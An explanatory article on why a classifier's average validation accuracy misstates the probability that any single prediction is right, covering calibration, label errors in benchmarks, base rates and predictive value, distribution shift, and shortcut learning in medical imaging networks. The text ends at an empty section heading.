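# Why a neural network's validation accuracy does not say how likely one prediction is to be true

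## What validation accuracy measures and what a user wants to know

Validation accuracy, the figure usually reported for a neural network that sorts things into classes, is the share of test examples on which the network's output matches the recorded answer. A network that matches on 900 of 1,000 examples has an accuracy of 90%. Because this is an average over many cases, the chance that one particular output is true can be far from 90%, although users often assume it is 90%.

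### How a network arrives at an output

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns numbers that a person or a program can interpret as an answer. A classifier is a network that picks its answer from a fixed set of classes. To train one, developers collect examples for which someone has recorded an answer, called the label. A program then adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs fit the labels better.

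*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through an example with three classes: cat, chicken and dog. For one image, the network gives cat a raw score, or logit, of 1.0, chicken 2.2 and dog 0.3. Logits can be negative and can have any sum. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. It then divides each of these by their total, 13.09, to get 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier outputs the class with the largest number, chicken, with a confidence of 0.69.

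Training uses the same numbers. For each example, the program computes a loss, here the negative logarithm of the number that softmax gave to the labelled class. If the label is chicken, the loss is about 0.37. If the label is dog, it is about 2.3, because a confident mistake produces a large loss. The program then adjusts the weights, which raises the logit of the labelled class and lowers the others.

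Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. Multiplying the three logits by four raises the softmax score for chicken from 0.69 to 0.99, but the prediction is still chicken. Doing the same for every test example would raise confidence without changing accuracy. Softmax also doesn't guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.69 are right 69% of the time. The blog post *Prediction Scores are not Probabilities* describes a small network, about 95% accurate, whose predictions with scores around 0.80 were all correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct predictions, and it must be measured separately from accuracy.

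### Testing on held-out data

A good score on the training examples is no evidence that a network will do well on new ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* points out that a program could memorise every training example with its label, score 100% on them, and still have to guess on any new input. Developers therefore exclude some labelled examples, called held-out data, from training. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the procedure. Developers divide the examples at random, often two thirds for training and one third for testing. They train the network on the first part, have it predict the labels of the second, and count how often the predictions match the labels.

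Held-out data usually come in two portions. Developers train several versions of a network with different settings and keep the one that scores best on the validation data. They save the test data for the end and, in strict practice, use them once. They need separate test data because a version that happens to suit the validation examples is more likely to come first, so its score on those examples tends to be a little too high. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, builds this split into its rules. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied over a hundred of its competitions, in which entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one held-out set, while the organisers used a separate set only once, to decide the final ranking.

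In practice, many projects use a single held-out set for both validation and testing, or swap the two names. The distinction matters less to someone with a single prediction than to the developer, because a clean test set removes a bias from the measured accuracy, but the result is still an average over many predictions.

### Accuracy as a mean of individual probabilities

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output on an input *x*, and let *y* be the label. Accuracy is the fraction of *n* held-out examples on which *f*(*x*) = *y*. It estimates what Raschka defines as one minus the probability of a wrong prediction on a case drawn from the distribution that generated the data. The estimate therefore applies to new cases only if they come from the same source as the held-out examples. Under distribution shift, when the two sources differ, the estimate no longer has a basis.

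The user asks about something narrower. Detavernier (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, gives the example of a patient whose own health is at stake, who cares less about average performance than about whether to rely on the prediction in this particular case. In symbols, the patient wants

*r*(*x*) = the probability that the output *f*(*x*) is true, given that the input is *x*.

We can speak of the probability that a prediction is true because the input often doesn't determine the answer. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. A network that labels such photos "shirt" is right on 60% of them.

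Suppose for the moment that every label is true. Then the two quantities stand in an exact relation:

accuracy = the sum, over all inputs *x*, of (how often *x* occurs) × *r*(*x*).

Accuracy is the mean of *r*(*x*), the probability each user wants to know, with common inputs counting more than rare ones. If *r*(*x*) is the same for every input, it equals the accuracy, and a user can take the accuracy as the probability for their own input. If *r*(*x*) varies, the accuracy may be a poor estimate of it for any particular input.

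*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the same relation for a classifier with two classes. In its example, the classifier gets 80 of 100 positive cases and 810 of 900 negative cases right, so its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.89. If the proportion of positives changes, the accuracy changes too, even though the classifier is the same. The paper therefore treats accuracy as a property of both the test set and the model. When 1% of cases are positive, a rule that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but misses every positive case.

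That breakdown groups cases by their true class, which the user does not know. To help the user, a breakdown must group cases by something the user can see, such as the quality of a scan or the language of a text.

### Two networks that both score 90%

Two neural networks, A and B, classify the same 1,000 test cases. Of these, 800 are easy and 200 are hard, and anyone who looks at a case can tell which kind it is. Network A is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Network B is right 99% of the time on the easy cases and 54% of the time on the hard ones. If the counts match these rates exactly, the results are as follows.

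| | 800 easy cases | 200 hard cases | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 720 right (90%) | 180 right (90%) | 900 right (90%) |
| Network B | 792 right (99%) | 108 right (54%) | 900 right (90%) |

Both developers report 90% accuracy, which implies a 10% chance of error. A user can apply that figure to any case with network A, but it is wrong for every case with network B, where the chance of error is 1% on an easy case and 46% on a hard one. Of network B's 100 errors, 92 fall among the 200 hard cases.

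The mean does limit how many cases can have a high chance of error. If the average chance of error is 10%, at most a fifth of cases can have an error chance of 50% or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 10%. Network B is close to that limit. The limit is useful to someone responsible for the whole batch, but it doesn't show which cases have the high error chance.

Real systems can be much like network B. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed it was wrong on 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

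Networks with the same accuracy can also get different cases wrong. Developers choose how to prepare the data, what type of model to use and what to optimise. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) note in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that different choices often lead to models of similar accuracy that decide individual cases differently. One model may reject a job applicant whom another, equally accurate, would have accepted. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that this disagreement was concentrated on specific cases, and that the cases models usually got right were also the ones they agreed on.

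Models that perform almost equally well on a group of patients can give the same patient very different risk estimates. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models differed in training sample, modelling method, how the tumour was measured and which hospital supplied the data. Average performance on the group stayed high and nearly constant. Yet even with 10,000 patients in each training sample, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient. Part of that spread comes from differences between hospitals and measurements, so it is wider than a developer would see from retraining one model on similar data.

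### What a larger test set adds

The 90% in the example is itself uncertain, since another 1,000 cases would have given a slightly different count. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in an informal search of psychology articles that fewer than half of those reporting such figures for language models gave any measure of this uncertainty. The textbook calculation treats each test case as a toss of a weighted coin that comes up "right" with some fixed probability. With an observed share *p* of right answers among *n* cases, the 95% confidence interval is

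*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 900 right out of 1,000 this is 0.90 ± 0.0186, or about 88.1% to 91.9%. The "95%" means that if developers drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The interval estimates accuracy across all cases, but it is easy to misread as the range of chances that individual predictions are right. For Network B, none of those individual chances fall within the interval.

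The textbook formula for the interval goes wrong on small test sets with high scores. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) discusses a reported accuracy of 95.0% in classifying autism, measured on 60 people. That would correspond to 57 correct answers, and one more error would have lowered the score by 1.67 points. The textbook formula puts the upper end of the interval at 100.5%, which is impossible. *Beyond Anatomy* gets 86.3% to 98.3% with a better formula, the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook method, which rests on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. For 900 correct answers out of 1,000, the Wilson interval is 88.0% to 91.7%, almost the same as the textbook one.

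More test data make the interval narrower, but halving its width takes four times as many cases. With 90,000 right out of 100,000, it runs from 89.8% to 90.2%. The interval is the same for network A and network B because the formula uses only the score and the number of cases. Running the test many times and comparing the spread of their scores would not distinguish the networks either. A case drawn at random has a 90% chance of coming out right under either network, so the total number right varies by the same amount from one test to the next.

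Sorting the original 1,000 results by kind of case is enough to distinguish the two networks, but the estimates for each group are less precise. On the 200 hard cases, network B's 54% has an interval of roughly 47% to 61%, and each further subdivision leaves fewer cases in every group. Someone also has to guess which features matter and have access to the individual results, which are often missing. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full.

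### What accuracy is good for

Accuracy is still useful for comparing models, which is its main use in research. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes the recipe behind the field's benchmarks as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training set and ranking the models on the test set. A test can rank models correctly even when it misstates their accuracy. Raschka gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If the test understates all of them by ten points, the order is still correct, but the figure reported for the best model is ten points too low.

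Accuracy also lets a user forecast how many errors a large batch will contain. Someone who runs either network on 10,000 new cases from the same source should expect about 1,000 errors, with a range of 800 to 1,200 to allow for uncertainty in the 90% and chance in the new batch. An office can use that forecast to plan how many corrections it will have to make. The forecast can also be enough to justify using a model. Barreñada and colleagues argue that benefit across a population is sufficient reason to base decisions on a model, even where its estimates for individuals are unreliable.

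Judging a single output from the average accuracy takes several checks. The first are what the test counted as a correct answer, whether the new case comes from the tested population, and whether the network's confidence matches how often it is right. If confidence doesn't match, the next step is to find out why and correct it. The remaining checks are whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how far a group's frequency applies to one case. Answers from language models need some methods of their own. The last step is to decide what to tell the user.

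## Check what counted as a correct answer in the test

A test program compares the network's output with the label and counts a match as correct, whether or not the label is true. In the previous section, we assumed that every label was true. If some labels are false, the measured accuracy can be too low or too high, depending on whether the network makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels.

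### How false labels change the score

In a hypothetical task with two classes and 10,000 test cases, network C gives the true answer on 95% of the cases. The labels are wrong on 5% of the cases, independently of the network's errors.

| | Label true | Label false |
|---|---|---|
| Network C right | 9,025 | 475 |
| Network C wrong | 475 | 25 |

The program counts 9,025 matches where the network and the label are both right. It also counts 25 where both are wrong, because two wrong answers must match when there are only two classes. Network C therefore scores 90.5%, although it is right 95% of the time. In half of its 950 apparent errors, the network is right and the label is wrong.

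Network D learned from labels by the same people and learned to repeat their mistakes. It scores 100% because it matches every label, including the false ones, but it too is right 95% of the time.

If a share *e* of the labels is false, the true accuracy can differ from the measured accuracy by at most *e*. With a measured accuracy of 90% and 5% false labels, the true accuracy is between 85% and 95%. A developer can be more exact only if the label errors are unrelated to the network's errors. With two classes, the true accuracy is then (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), where *m* is the measured accuracy. In this example, that is 94.4%. In practice the errors are often related, because people and networks tend to confuse the same things, such as tigers and cheetahs.

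### Audits of image datasets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited the test data of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. A program compared each label with the probabilities a trained network gave to the classes, and flagged the labels that fitted worst. Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

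About half of the flagged labels were false. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for quick drawings. In ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, the workers confirmed label errors in 2,916 of the 50,000 validation images, or about 6%. That is a minimum, because the workers saw only flagged images. When experts checked 1,000 images that the program had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%.

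The rate of label errors depends heavily on what counts as an error. For more than half of the problems in those unflagged images, the label was right but another class also fitted. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators, who could record several classes for one image. They put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%, including the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all images show more than one class.

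The new labels also show which networks had learned the mistakes in the old ones. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, partly because the new scoring accepts any of several valid classes. Where the old label was the single valid class, EVA-02 was right 97% of the time and GPT-5.4 81%. But on the 2,763 images whose single valid class differs from the old label, EVA-02 was right only 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4, despite its much higher overall score. The annotators could see other models' suggestions, which may have influenced some of their choices.

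Northcutt and colleagues had seen the same reversal among 34 older networks. On the images whose labels they could correct, the network that best matched the false labels ranked 29th on the corrected labels. This is partly because an output that matches a false label can't also match the true one. Over the whole test set, the corrections hardly changed the ranking.

### Audits of answer keys

A benchmark for language models is usually a set of questions with an answer key that serves as the labels. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues (2025) that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. In an Arabic counterpart, wrong answers in the key limit the achievable score to about 96%.

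Tests written by experts can contain errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a benchmark written and vetted by mathematicians. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while the ranking stayed similar. The old scores were too low because the test had marked correct answers wrong.

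Programming benchmarks grade a model's code by running tests on it instead of comparing it with a written key, and the tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model did not solve them consistently. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions.

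That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors looked at questions that models had failed. *From Small to Large* (2026) also used a selected sample. An AI auditor checked the answer keys for 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key the auditor doubted. They rejected 125 keys, about 20%, but 552 of the questions had been selected because leading models disagreed on them or every model missed them. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points.

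Models disagreeing with the answer key is, on its own, weak evidence that the key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. The key was wrong on 23.8% of the about 1,000 flagged questions and correct on 65.4%.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses differences in models' ability to find questions with false answer keys. Abler models usually match the key more often than weaker ones, even on hard questions, but they match it less often when the key is false. Land and Bikel gave 114 models about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They then ranked the questions by how much better the results fit a curve in which matches fall with ability than one in which they rise. A model that weighed several other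 models' opinions classified 95% of the top 200 questions as having false keys. Many of the errors came from mechanical rules, such as marking a reply as better because it met a format requirement. Others had been copied from older benchmarks into newer ones.

Most of these audits now depend on AI judges, which often disagree. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) had three models review suspect labels in a set of paired replies, where each label records which reply people preferred. One model confirmed 191 errors. At least two models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38.

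The labels in benchmarks made of difficult cases need especially careful checking. A developer who collects the images that networks get wrong will also collect mislabeled images, because a correct output on a mislabeled image is counted as wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, have false labels.

### Cases on which experts disagree

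Competent people sometimes give different answers to the same case. The usual practice is to ask several annotators and record the majority's answer. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) point out in *The worst of both worlds* that the label then no longer shows how the votes split.

Suppose seven of ten dermatologists call a spot on the skin a melanoma and three call it a harmless mole, so the image is labeled "melanoma". A network that answers "melanoma" on a hundred such images scores 100%, and a developer who compares the network's confidence with the labels will conclude that it should be 100% confident. But a dermatologist picked at random would agree with the network only 70% of the time.

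Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured how much this matters. They used temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides all the logits by one number. In one run, they chose that number to fit the majority labels, and in another, to fit the answer of one randomly chosen annotator per case. Then they measured the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the frequency of correct outputs. They drew the "correct" answer to each case at random from the annotators' answers and averaged over 100 draws.

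In an artificial dataset with three clusters, 70% of the answers in the middle cluster were one class and 30% another. Scaling the confidence to fit the majority labels cut the calibration error measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error measured against the mixed answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. A developer with only the majority labels would not have seen that the confidence got worse.

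They then tested two networks on each of four datasets. These are the calibration errors for one network on each:

| Dataset | Answers per case | Scaled to majority labels | Scaled to one random answer per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | about 51 people | 4.29% | 1.45% |
| ChaosNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 100 people | 10.55% | 2.82% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 9 simulated | 18.72% | 10.09% |
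| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 5 simulated | 22.25% | 5.07% |

Tao and colleagues found that a more flexible correction brought no real gain when they fitted it to the majority labels, but cut the error by 55% to 87% when they fitted it to all the annotators' answers. The choice of labels, not the correction method, had limited the result. The skin figures are weaker evidence than the other two because the dermatologists' answers came from a simulation, based on a table of how often doctors confuse one condition with another, that made every image of a given condition equally ambiguous.

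Annotators can also agree on a wrong answer. Whether one sentence follows from another may depend only on how people read them, but a biopsy can often show whether a skin lesion is melanoma. If 70% of dermatologists call a lesion melanoma, that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that it is. A patient who wants to know that chance needs a network tested against biopsy results.

### Labels that stand in for something else

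A label can be accurate but measure something other than what the user wants to know. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what people want to measure. Hullman and colleagues use the example of academic success, which datasets often reduce to a few stand-ins that favour some groups over others. A network that predicts grades correctly 95% of the time may be less reliable at predicting academic success in any broader sense.

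*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that even a large, clean test drawn from the right population measures performance only on the task as the dataset defines it. Volkov and colleagues note that an ImageNet label usually comes from the search query that found the image, and often does not name the most prominent object. A network that names that object can therefore be marked wrong.

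### Choosing among models on the same data

A network's score tends to be too high if developers used the same data to choose the network. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them on the same 1,000 cases. Chance alone moves each score up or down by about one point. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 scores will be about 91.8% on average, nearly two points too high. Real versions share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

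The gap between a network's accuracy on the test cases and its accuracy on new ones can grow when developers look at the scores, change the design and test again, because each round fits the network more closely to the test cases. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes adjusting a model's settings on the test data as common practice.

The measured harm from tuning to the validation data has mostly been modest. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that in about 60% of tuning runs, this tuning did not leave developers with a worse model on new data. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in their study of Kaggle competitions.

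### The ImageNet replication

Researchers had been testing networks on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set to see whether the scores would hold (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and paid online workers to check them using nearly the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The network that did best on the old images scored 82.9% on those and 72.2% on the new ones.

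Chance can't explain a fall of that size, because with 10,000 images it would shift accuracy by about one point either way. Recht and colleagues also argue that reuse of the old images wasn't the main cause. If developers had been fitting their networks to those images, later networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. But each point gained on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the networks' ranking hardly changed. This evidence doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount.

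They attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who accepted it as an example of its class. Accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set when they chose the images with the highest shares, and about 12 points lower when they chose images whose shares matched those in the original set. All of these images had correct labels, so a detail of the selection changed accuracy by about 14 points.

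In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why even the matched images were harder. Recht and colleagues had asked only about ten workers per image to estimate the share who would agree with its label, so some poor images got high shares by luck. This happened more often with the new images because they came from a pool with more poor candidates. When 40 new workers judged each image, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this difference, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points, so reuse of the old test set can explain little of the drop.

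### Leakage and contamination

Leakage happens when information from the test cases gets into training. One scan of a patient may be in the training set and another in the test set, or the input may include something recorded after the outcome, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis. If a network is right on 85% of new cases but has memorised copies of a fifth of the test cases, it scores 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 100% = 88% on the test.

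Duplicates are easy to overlook. Northcutt and colleagues found duplicate images in a well-known dataset, and *From Small to Large* reports ten pairs of identically worded questions in a medical dataset. A developer can check for leakage by removing near-copies, or by keeping all of a patient's cases in either the training set or the test set, then retraining and retesting the model. A clear fall in accuracy suggests that the first score was too high.

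Language models have a related problem, called contamination. They learn from public text, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public code, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for at least some of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise could come from better models, contamination or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

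Incorrect answer keys can help detect contamination, because a competent model should disagree with them. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with incorrect keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. That model may have been trained on the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used corrected labels for a similar check on a test of word meanings. A model that had memorised the published labels would keep giving the old answers and lose accuracy on the corrected items. The results suggested real competence, although a model could still have memorised correct usage from elsewhere.

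### Relabelling a sample and keeping a clean test set

The most direct way to check the labels is to have experts relabel some of the test cases. The sample needs to include both cases where the network matched the label and cases where it didn't. If experts recheck only network C's 950 mismatches, they will find 475 false labels and raise its score from 90.5% to 95.25%, which is close to its true accuracy. Network D has no mismatches, so the same procedure leaves its score at 100%. A random sample of 200 of its matches would contain about 10 false labels, from which the experts could estimate that between 2.7% and 9.0% of all the labels are false.

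Experts should give their own answer before they see the label or the network's output, since either could sway them. They will find some cases that they can't settle. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of a difficult exam for language models, argues that keeping a flawed question biases the results, while dropping a valid one mainly reduces coverage. That holds if the dropped questions are otherwise typical, but if they are mostly the hardest ones, the remaining test is too easy and the accuracy too high.

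Where experts may disagree, developers should use several annotators and keep every answer. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that one answer per case is enough to correct a network's confidence overall, if the annotator for each case is chosen at random. But at least two answers to the same case are needed to show that it is disputed.

A test set is a clean test only until developers use its results to change the network. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and turning each into validation data after use. If accuracy is lower on a fresh set than on the old one by more than chance would explain, reuse of the old set is one possible cause. The new cases may also be harder, as the ImageNet replication showed.

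## Check whether the case comes from the population that was tested

Even a clean test with true labels measures accuracy on only one population. A new case may come from a different one, where the outcome is rarer, the inputs look different, or the same input has a different meaning. Any of these differences can change how likely an output is to be true, and a rarer outcome can do so without changing the accuracy.

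### Base rates and positive predictive value

The base rate is how common an outcome is in a population. Suppose a network screens people for a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of ill people it labels positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it labels negative. If both are 95%, the network is right about 95% of both groups, so its accuracy is 95% at any base rate.

Someone with a positive output needs a different figure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive outputs that are truly positive. Here are the results for 10,000 people in two populations:

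| | Half are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people with a positive output | 4,750 | 95 |
| Healthy people with a positive output | 250 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

When 1% of 10,000 people are ill, the network produces 495 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people and 95 correct alarms among the 100 ill people. Negative outputs become more reliable, with only 5 of the 9,410 wrong.

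Bayes' rule gives the PPV for any base rate *b*. A positive output can come about in two ways. A share *b* × sensitivity of the population is ill and gets a positive output, and a share (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity) is healthy and gets one too. The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of both:

PPV = *b* × sensitivity / (*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity)).

With a base rate of 1%, this is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%.

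Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of positive cases than the population does, because a random sample would include too few to learn from. *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI* (2026) describes a network that detects an unusual artery in knee scans. The artery was present in 37.7% of the scans used for development but in only 6.0% of an outside set chosen to resemble ordinary practice. Accuracy and specificity stayed stable on the outside set, but the share of positive predictions that were correct (the PPV) fell.

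Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct, can vary widely for a single task. Several networks detect a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025), their PPV was 4.9% to 6.9% in outpatient clinics and 32.0% to 83.3% in groups where the condition was more common. The studies also used different networks and thresholds, so how common the condition was doesn't explain the whole difference.

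### Adjusting a probability to a new base rate

If a network gives a probability instead of a plain yes or no, the user can adjust it. The first step is to turn the probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). If the base rate was *b*₁ in the tested population and is *b*₂ in the new one, then

new odds = old odds × [*b*₂/(1 − *b*₂)] / [*b*₁/(1 − *b*₁)].

Suppose the network estimates an 80% chance that a patient is ill, and half of the tested population was ill. The odds of illness are then 4 to 1. If the patient instead comes from a population where 1% are ill, the odds are 4 × (1/99) = 0.04, which is a probability of 3.9%.

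The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a patient is ill, given the input, are the odds before seeing the input multiplied by how many times more common that input is among ill people than among healthy ones. The formula replaces the first factor with the new population's odds and keeps the second. It therefore assumes that ill people in the new population resemble those in the old one, and that healthy people do too. It also assumes that 80% was the right probability in the tested population.

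*The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (2026) similarly recommends that developers recompute published predictive values for the base rate where the model will be used. They should report the new values beside the original figures and state the assumptions behind them.

The assumption can fail because whatever makes an outcome rarer often changes the cases as well. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, evaluated software that checks photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for retinal damage. None of the 1,051 patients had damage that doctors already knew about, and none turned out to have a severe case. The software flagged 271 patients, including all 25 who needed a specialist, so its PPV for such cases was 9.2%. But it found only 59.5% of the patients with any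 damage, because it missed many mild cases. It would probably find a larger share in a clinic with more severe cases, so using the 59.5% there and changing only the base rate would give the wrong PPV.

### Changes in the inputs and in what they mean

Distribution shift can also take the form of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. Network B from the first section was right on 99% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones, so its accuracy was 90% when 20% of cases were hard. If 60% are hard, its accuracy falls to 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 54% = 72%, although its chance of error on each kind of case has not changed. Network A stays at 90% because it is equally accurate on both kinds.

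That calculation reweights the results for each group to match the new mix. It works only if the test contained enough cases of every kind that now occurs. If a hospital buys a scanner that isn't in the test data, the calculation has no results for that scanner to reweight.

The relation between input and outcome can also change, which is usually called concept shift. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan give the example of COVID-19, where many early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A patient with the same symptoms as an earlier patient could then have a different probability of infection. Reweighting can't correct for this, because the old error rate for that kind of patient no longer applies.

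Using a network can itself cause such a shift. If doctors treat the patients it flags, fewer of them may become ill, and correct warnings will look like false alarms in later data.

### Shortcut learning in chest X-ray networks

A network may score well through shortcut learning, which means using a cue that happens to correlate with the label in the data but has nothing to do with the outcome. Held-out data from the same source contain the same cue, so testing on them doesn't expose the problem.

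Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and it had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both. The AUC is the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

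Because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, a network could lower its loss in training by recognising the hospital. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test.

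Knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help distinguish between patients at the same hospital. The jointly trained network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had supplied none for training.

To test whether the difference in base rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of patients always had pneumonia, and only the split between the hospitals changed. Three of the five sets gave these AUCs:

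| Pneumonia rate at the NIH and Mount Sinai | Held-out images from both | Images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better on held-out data as the gap between the hospitals widened. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, and the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 could be partly due to chance. The difference between the two columns in the lower rows is too large to be explained by chance.

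Zech and colleagues also trained a network on Mount Sinai images alone. With the threshold set at each hospital to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, its PPV was 48.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at the NIH. The lower base rate alone would have lowered the PPV to about 2%. The rest of the fall came from specificity, which dropped from 43.2% to 17.5%.

Many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a hospital system in Spain.

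They then edited the images to find out which cues mattered. In one pair of X-rays, one positive and one negative, they swapped the markers that show the patient's left or right side. Although the lungs in the negative image had not changed, the swap multiplied the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave that patient by about a million, more than almost all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size.

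A good result at a second hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise, at new hospitals as well as old ones, a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If more men than women are infected in both places, a network that relies on sex will pass both tests.

### Performance in use

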